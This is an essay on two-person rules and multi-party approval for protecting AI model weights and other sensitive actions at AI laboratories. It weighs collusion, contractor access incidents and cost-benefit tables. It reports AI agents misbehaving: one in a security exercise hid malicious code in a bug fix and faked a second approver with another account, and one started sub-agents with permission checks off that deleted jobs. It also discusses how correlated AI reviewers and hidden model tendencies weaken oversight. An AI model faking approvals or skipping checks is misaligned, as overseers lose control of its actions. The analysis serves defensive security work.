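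RAND's level 3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 are easy to confuse, but RAND's level covers both criminal syndicates and insiders, while ASL-3 covers the syndicates but not insiders who can access the weights. A laboratory that meets ASL-3 therefore may not meet RAND's level 3. RAND also advised developers to give fewer people access to the weights, which lowers the risk of collusion without adding approvals.

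In June 2024, OpenAI described a rule similar to Anthropic's. Researchers who wanted access to storage containing model weights needed approval from more than one party, and permissions for sensitive resources expired after a set time. The description implies that approval was mandatory and had to come from at least two parties. It is more than two years old, and OpenAI has tightened its security since then, so it is better evidence of what the company did in 2024 than of what it does now.

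Google's engineers have published more than either company about how multi-party authorisation works, but their account covers Google's production systems in general and does not establish that the same rule protects Google DeepMind's model weights.

Anthropic may look worse than its competitors partly because it publishes more. After the August report, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) observed that no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards. A company that doesn't disclose which insiders its rules leave out may have the same gap.

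### Contractors who did not need the weights

In April 2026 someone outside Anthropic told the company that a few contractors were using models they were not supposed to have. The contractors worked for data-labelling vendors, companies that pay people to write and rate conversations with AI models. They had exploited a flaw in their work platform to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. The models they could use included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable.

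The Next Web reports that the route was open for several weeks and that Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of them. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. Nobody took any model weights or customer data.

A two-person rule for copying weights could not have prevented this, because the contractors never asked to copy them. But they still got part of what a thief would want, because Mythos Preview ran on this route without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Their access was less dangerous than a stolen copy, because Anthropic could end it. Anthropic could have applied a two-person rule to this route too, for example by requiring a second person to approve any new key for an unfiltered model. That would have helped only if the flaw did not also let the contractors bypass the approval.

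The same platforms had a much larger gap from May 2025 to April 2026, when the biological filters did not run on any of their traffic, about 133 million exchanges with roughly 50,000 people. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught. Such a setting would suit an insider who wanted to disable a safeguard without leaving evidence. Anthropic later searched the saved conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

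The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these 50,000 people. Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even fairly unsophisticated attackers, and that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of them. Vetting matters because a two-person rule depends on most people being honest. If an attacker can place several people in the same contractor workforce, requiring two people does little to stop the attack.

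### When one of the two parties is an AI

AI models increasingly do the work that two-person rules were meant to control. Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems, according to The Next Web. In February 2026, Anthropic said that humans reviewed code before it entered the company's shared codebases. A Claude model also checked proposed changes for common errors, obvious security weaknesses and differences between what a change was supposed to do and what it did.

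An AI is useful as an extra reader because it does not get bored and can read every change in full. The minimum number of people who must collude to get around the rule is at risk only when the AI replaces one of the two people.

Suppose an engineer asks Claude to write a code change and then approves it herself. The record shows an author and a reviewer, but only one person has taken part. She could have Claude write a function that leaks the weights, perhaps in harmless-looking pieces, and then approve it. A rule meant to require two people should therefore count an engineer and the AI agents she directs as one party. Anthropic's published description does not make clear whether the person who instructed Claude can also be the human reviewer.

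Replacing both people with AI models creates another problem, because two copies of one model are not independent. They have the same weights and the same training, so they tend to have the same blind spots. If a reviewer misses a fraction *m* of malicious changes, and a second reviewer misses a fraction *c* of those that the first one missed, the share that gets past both is

missed by both = m × c

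When reviewers are independent and equally good, *c* equals *m*, but *c* could be close to one when both are copies of the same model reading the same text.

Anthropic tested one such reviewer, a Claude model that monitors the company's coding agents, on 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks, and it caught 91%. A second monitor that was equally good and fully independent would reduce the share missed from 9% to about 0.8%. If the second monitor were instead a copy that missed 80% of the attacks the first one missed, the share would fall only to 7.2%. The 80% is an assumption, and giving each copy different instructions might lower it. The monitor may catch fewer than 91% of real attacks, since AI models generated parts of the examples.

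Shared intentions would be worse than shared blind spots. At the one-in-a-thousand rate used earlier, the chance that two independent people are both willing to help steal the weights is one in a million. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that training has left a model with a hidden tendency to help. Every copy would have that tendency, so the chance that two copies would both help is still about one in a thousand, and adding 50 more copies would barely change it. A human conspirator also risks approaching a colleague who will report her. A willing model would face less of that risk because its copies are likely to be willing too.

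Even if the model has no fault, an engineer can get around the two-person rule by writing the instructions for both the agent that requests access and the agent that approves it. Using models from two different companies would make a shared flaw less likely, but the engineer could still control both.

AI agents can also try to fake a second party. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models that had internet access and some of their safeguards removed. In ten runs the models took unauthorised action against real targets, according to ai.rud.is. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a change to a real open-source project that hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix. It then used another account it controlled to make it look as though someone else had approved the change. Human attackers have long used the same trick, but an agent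 can create and operate the extra accounts much faster. Requiring a person to touch a physical security key is a partial defence, because software cannot do that. Once the person has logged in, though, an agent on the same computer may be able to use the session.

Agents can cause damage without deceiving anyone. In a case Anthropic described, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Nobody was monitoring the agents, and Anthropic learned about them only because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs, but cannot be sure without a record. The employee had authorised the task as a whole, and no second person approved the deletion. Anthropic has since added controls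 it thinks would very probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

A safer way to use an AI reviewer is to let it block a request but never approve one in place of a person. The researcher would then need a human approver and a clean result from the AI, so at least two people would still have to agree even if the AI were useless. The drawback is false alarms. In February 2026 Anthropic's monitor of coding agents was flagging about 10,000 items a week. Other Claude models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read about 20 of the transcripts. If every flag had stopped an employee's work until a person looked at it, the company would have needed a large team to review them. Requests for weights are much rarer than coding commands, so a laboratory could more easily use an AI veto for them.

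Anthropic has also asked Claude to review the company itself. Before publishing the August risk report, it let a copy of its Mythos 5 model read internal documents, messages and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. Claude began by noting its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It judged one section too reassuring and objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident Claude considered especially informative. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. The review was evidently useful, but it was not independent, because Anthropic chose the reviewer, supplied its information and decided what to do with its answer.

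### What outsiders can verify

The published rules mostly describe mandatory dual approval. None of them describes cryptographic m-of-n control.

| Published rule | Strength | Stated floor | What remains unclear to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 proposal for all critical AI systems | Mandatory | 2 | How many of its own systems meet it |
| Anthropic's two-party control for weights | Mandatory | 2 | Exceptions, redacted caveats and who can change the rule |
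| Anthropic's human review of shared code | Unclear whether software enforces it everywhere | 2, if author and reviewer are different people | Whether someone can review code that she told Claude to write |
| Anthropic's 2026 recommendation on insiders with the highest access | Controls, monitoring or both | None | Whether any developer will adopt it |
| OpenAI's 2024 rule for weights | Mandatory | At least 2 | Whether it still applies in the same form |

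The stated floor is easy to read from these descriptions, but the effective floor is harder to estimate. An outsider would need to know who can edit the list of approvers, who administers the approvers' laptops and whether anyone at a cloud provider can reach the weights alone. Anthropic has good reason not to publish a list of weaknesses, but its policy is to share the final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. The redactions therefore hide the weaknesses much better from outside hackers than from insiders, whom a two-person rule is supposed to restrain. Sharing the reports widely also lets those employees object if the public version is misleading.

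Some outsiders have seen more than the public. Anthropic said auditors had examined the early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. According to ai.rud.is, a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI use and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. The exercise did not test two-party control.

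Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed the procedures in its policy, not how well its protections work. The company must get a fuller external review when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. The trust that helps govern the company can also require a review of all or part of any risk report, though the results may stay private. As of August 2026, the trust had not asked for one, according to The Next Web.

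A laboratory could publish some useful figures without helping a thief much. It could say how many people can request the weights, what share of requests approvers refuse, and how often approvers catch improper requests planted to test them. It could also state whether an administrator needs a second person's approval to change the rule.

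## Which strength suits which action

AI developers' published rules mostly concern model weights, but a laboratory also has to decide what to require for thousands of other actions, from starting an experiment to signing a finished model. Barrett and colleagues suggest classifying access by the damage someone could do with it, rather than protecting all access equally. In their example, reading or editing a company's least sensitive data is low risk, but access to the underlying infrastructure is high risk whatever data it holds.

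### Five questions about an action

A laboratory can choose a rule for an action by asking how much harm the action could cause, whether that harm is reversible, how often people need the action, how fast it must happen, and how capable the likely recruiter of insiders is.

If people can undo the harm an action causes, reviewing it afterwards may work almost as well as reviewing it beforehand. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose AI agents wrote an entire software product of about a million lines of code. The team merged roughly 1,500 changes in five months, and human review was optional. Lopopolo argues that at this pace "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", though the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that makes few changes. The product was an internal trial version with hundreds of users, so a bad change would probably have inconvenienced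 some colleagues until an agent fixed it. Nobody can fix a leak of model weights this way. RAND (2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Prevention is worth more when an action could do more harm, and its burden depends largely on the number of requests. A strong rule is therefore easy to justify for an action that is dangerous and rare. If an action is dangerous and common, the laboratory should first try to separate the routine requests from the unusual ones.

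Most urgent actions, such as suspending an account, reduce somebody's access, so one person can usually take them safely. If an urgent action would increase access, the laboratory needs approvers on call.

Who is likely to recruit insiders affects how many approvers the laboratory needs and where it should find them. In the preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for state operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND points out that such a recruiter can invent an identity and a goal to suit the employee, so an engineer who thinks AI is advancing too fast might believe she is helping a campaign to slow it down. He also may not need to recruit existing staff. *AI Security Priorities* describes applicants who use stolen identities and AI-generated images to get remote IT jobs. A third approver from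 the same team therefore adds little protection against such a recruiter.

### When a stronger rule pays for itself

A stronger rule is worth adopting when

ΔP × L > ΔC

where ΔP is the fall in the yearly chance of a loss, L is the size of the loss, and ΔC is the added yearly cost in delay and staff time. The break-even loss is ΔC / ΔP.

In the invented laboratory, 200 researchers made 400 requests a week to copy weights, and one approval for each cost about 183 hours a week. Over 50 working weeks, at an assumed $200 an hour, that is $1.83 million a year. Moving from an advisory rule to mandatory dual approval cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 18.1% to 1.75%, or by 16.4 percentage points, if every willing person or pair succeeds. The rule therefore pays for itself if the loss would exceed

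$1.83 million / 0.164 ≈ $11 million

*AI Security Priorities* estimates that model weights could be worth billions of dollars, so a leading model easily passes this test. It would probably still pass if only one in a hundred willing insiders or pairs managed a theft, which would raise the break-even loss to $1.1 billion. Idle machines have a smaller effect on the break-even loss. If one request in ten held up 1,000 reserved chips for 45 minutes, that would add $3 million to the yearly cost and raise the break-even loss to nearly $30 million.

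If a third person adds another five minutes of reading and another 45-minute wait, the cost rises by a further $1.83 million a year, but the chance of a theft falls only from 1.75% to 0.11%. Requiring a third person is worth the cost only if the loss would exceed $112 million, ten times the threshold for the second person.

Both figures are based on the assumptions that insiders turn malicious independently of one another and that approvers catch every malicious request they are not involved in. The table shows the effect of relaxing one assumption at a time.

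| Assumption | Loss above which a second person pays | Loss above which a third person pays |
|---|---|---|
| Independent insiders, attentive approvers | $11 million | $112 million |
| Insiders turn only in one bad year out of ten | $68 million | $67 million |
| A recruiter has a 1% yearly chance of winning over a whole group | $11 million | $113 million |
| Each honest approver grants 80% of malicious requests | $56 million | $62 million |

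If a layoff or another shared grievance makes several people willing to steal in the same year, each can more easily find an accomplice, so requiring a second person prevents fewer thefts. Requiring a third person then becomes about as valuable as requiring the second.

The possibility of joint recruitment barely changes the break-even losses, because an extra approval makes no difference to a recruiter who has won over everyone he needs. With $1 billion at stake, the remaining 1% chance of theft is an expected loss of $10 million a year. The laboratory can reduce that loss only by other means, such as giving fewer people access or limiting how fast data can leave.

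Inattention can make the rule a waste of money. If an honest approver grants a fraction *g* of malicious requests, a lone insider succeeds with probability *g*, and the break-even loss for the second person becomes

$11 million / (1 − *g*)

At *g* = 1 the laboratory spends $1.83 million a year and prevents nothing. A third person adds another chance that somebody will read the request, so she looks more useful in the last row than in the first. That advantage shrinks if the approvers rely on each other.

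The number of requests can matter as much as any of these assumptions. If pre-approved programs handle 95% of the copies, the remaining 20 requests a week cost about $92,000 a year. Not counting the cost of building the programs, adding a second person is then worth the money if the loss to be prevented is at least about $560,000, and adding a third if it is at least about $5.6 million.

Changes to the approval policy are rarer still. With 100 changes a year, a second approval would take about 46 hours and cost $9,200. Without it, any of the laboratory's six administrators could remove the controls alone, and there is a 0.6% chance each year that at least one would be willing to. The second approval prevents nearly all of that risk, so it pays for itself even if removing the controls would lead to a loss of only $1.5 million.

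At the other extreme, suppose each researcher starts 20 experiments a week. Approving all 4,000 would take 23% of staff time and cost about $18 million a year. Even if approval reduced the risk as much as it does for copies, it would pay for itself only if a bad experiment could cost $112 million. Most experiments could waste only a small fraction of that in computing.

All these dollar figures depend on the invented one-in-a-thousand chance that a person turns malicious in a given year. The ranking of the actions is more reliable than the amounts.

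### Seven actions in an AI laboratory

The table applies the five questions to a laboratory that holds a flagship model worth billions of dollars and expects states to try to recruit its staff. "Copying weights out" means sending them outside the clusters on the approved list.

| Action | Strength | Collusion floor | Acceptable wait | If approvers are absent | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
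| Running an ordinary experiment | Advisory | 1 | None | Run it and review a sample later | It is frequent, and a bad run wastes only computing |
| Merging research code | Advisory, with automated tests | 1 | A few hours | Merge it and review it the next day | Engineers can restore the previous version |
| Merging code that trains or guards a flagship model | Mandatory | 2, or 3 if the code can read the weights | One to two days | Keep using the last approved version | Sabotage could be costly and hard to find later |
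| Reading weights in place | Mandatory | 2 | One hour | Use functions that need no new approval | Output limits slow down a theft |
| Copying weights out | Cryptographic, 3 of 5 | 3 | One day | Postpone the copy | Nobody can take back a stolen copy |
| Changing the approval policy | Cryptographic, 3 of 5 | 3 | One day | Keep the old policy | A weaker policy can undo the other controls |
| Signing a model release or using a root key | Cryptographic, 3 of 5 | 3 | One week | Call the spare key holders, or postpone | It is rare, and people can plan for it |

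An ordinary experiment can run without prior approval only if it cannot reach the flagship weights. Thiergart and colleagues would keep those weights in isolated "weight enclaves", where staff may run only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed. Experiments would run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments, without the full human review. This separation lets researchers work quickly without giving each of them a way to steal the model. An experiment that is connected to the flagship weights should move to a stricter row of the table.

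For sensitive code, RAND recommends requiring at least two approvals, with no bypass such as a "force submit" button. To defend against leading state hackers, it adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing and merging a change to the software through which people access the weights. The delay gives other engineers time to see and block a malicious change that an attacker proposed and approved overnight from two employees' compromised computers. Code that can read the weights also needs a third approver, because otherwise two engineers could use it to get around the three-person rule for copying the weights.

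A researcher who reads weights in place could try to take them out a little at a time. RAND suggests letting approved researchers run any code on the weights but limiting how much each can take out, for example to one gigabyte a month. It also warns that a thief could store each weight less precisely and still have a useful model. A one-terabyte model that uses 16 bits per weight would shrink to 250 gigabytes at four bits. Two colluding researchers would need more than ten years to remove that much, but 50 would need only five months, so the laboratory also has to limit how many researchers have a quota.

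RAND would let up to 100 people use this kind of limited access, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Even without a second approval, the limit of 20 keeps the chance that at least one person is willing to steal the weights to 2.0% a year, close to the 1.75% chance of at least two willing people among 200. If copying also required dual approval, at least two of the 20 would have to be willing, and the chance of that is 0.019%. Some experts whom RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to something like the low tens, while others thought so large a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

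A third approver is harder to justify in a smaller group. With 20 eligible people and 20 requests a week, adding one is worth the cost only if the potential loss is at least about $490 million, assuming insiders turn independently. A flagship model may well be worth that much, but for an older model two approvers are probably enough. RAND would require several people to approve each full copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people, at least one of them a custodian from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The 3-of-5 rule in the table requires three, which is a judgement about a model worth billions.

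Changing the approval policy needs three people because copying weights out needs three. If fewer people could change the policy, they could reduce the number of approvals required for copying. A single member of the security team can still be allowed to tighten the policy, for instance by suspending all copying during an attack, but relaxing it again should take three signatures.

A release or root-key ceremony can usually wait a week. If fewer than three key holders can attend, the laboratory can keep serving the previous model. It should not give one person an emergency override for the signing key, because an insider who used it could make the servers accept a sabotaged model.

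### Why not use the strictest rule everywhere?

Applying the same strict rule to every action can increase the risk of theft because approvers' attention is limited, although it does prevent the laboratory from putting a dangerous action in the wrong category. Suppose that approvers grant 20% of malicious requests for weights when they see only requests for weights, but 80% when they must also approve every experiment. The yearly chance of a theft in the 200-person laboratory would then rise from 5.0% to 14.9%, despite thousands of additional approvals a week.

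In hospitals, ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* recommends double-checking only for carefully selected tasks, patients and drugs, and not for all high-risk drugs. ISMP notes that more than half of the studies in Koyama's review tested double-checking on all types of medication, and very few tested it on selected high-risk drugs alone. The review's disappointing results are therefore mostly evidence against checking everything. They do not establish that selective checks work better, although ISMP thinks they probably would.

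Frequent approvals also weaken the emergency override. Barrett and colleagues warn that without a culture of taking auditing seriously, audits can become "rubber stamps" and people can start using the override every day.

Misclassifying an action is dangerous. A function that returns one model weight at a time looks harmless, but an insider who calls it often enough could copy the model. Thiergart and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI chips, where an attacker combines operations that are each permitted. A laboratory should therefore classify an action by what someone could achieve by repeating it or combining it with others. If nobody is sure which category applies, the stricter one is the safer temporary choice.

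### Could monitoring replace approval?

Monitoring has advantages over approval. Researchers do not have to wait, and a reviewer who sees a month of activity may notice a pattern that is invisible in any single request. Monitoring can also expose two people who approve each other's thefts.

Its value depends on how much of the harm people can still undo. Suppose monitoring detects a fraction *d* of harmful acts and the laboratory can then recover a fraction *u* of the loss. The expected loss from an act falls from L to

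L × (1 − *d* × *u*)

If reviewers find 90% of harmful changes to research code and can undo 90% of the damage from those they find, monitoring removes 81% of the expected loss, which may be enough without a second approval. Almost none of the damage from stolen weights can be undone, even if every theft is detected afterwards. Monitoring may still deter insiders who fear being caught, but some recruited insiders will accept that risk.

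Monitoring behaviour can sometimes give a warning before a theft. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report in which people had noticed something worrying in almost 40% of cases where an employee was later convicted of taking data. Nobody is reported to have noticed anything in the other cases, so a laboratory cannot rely on colleagues to raise the alarm in time.

The case for monitoring is strongest when data can leave only slowly. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on the bandwidth leaving each weight enclave, which would prevent theft over the network even if other controls failed. Staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted disks. If the weights would take months to leave over the network, a reviewer who reads the logs every day has time to stop the transfer. Someone carrying a disk can remove the model in one trip, so disk transfers need approval in advance.

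Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. A laboratory that cannot make a tight limit work has a greater need to require approval before each transfer.

### Harms outside the rule's reach

A two-person rule can control only actions that somebody has a chance to refuse. An engineer who remembers how a model works can describe it to a competitor without anyone's permission. RAND notes that a model's architecture, the design of its network, is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", and that many more people need to know it than need to copy the weights. A laboratory can require approval before an engineer reads a design document, but it cannot control what the engineer says afterwards. Limiting how many people learn each secret is a better defence, though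 it makes collaboration harder.

The rule also does little to prevent harm from inaction. An administrator who notices a security flaw and deliberately leaves it open makes no request that a second person could reject. The laboratory can reduce this risk by making two people responsible for finding and fixing flaws, but then each may assume that the other is doing it.

Adding approvers would not stop someone outside the laboratory who can act without an employee's approval. For example, a hacker could exploit a flaw in the software that holds the weights, or a customer could train an imitation of the model on its answers.

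The most difficult case may be a harmful decision that the laboratory itself has authorised. RAND describes how an investor could promote a partnership that gives another institution legitimate access to the laboratory's systems, without the laboratory realising that a hostile state is behind it. Every approver might read the request carefully and approve it in good faith, because the contract is genuine. Executives could also knowingly sell access, and the people who should refuse may work for those executives.
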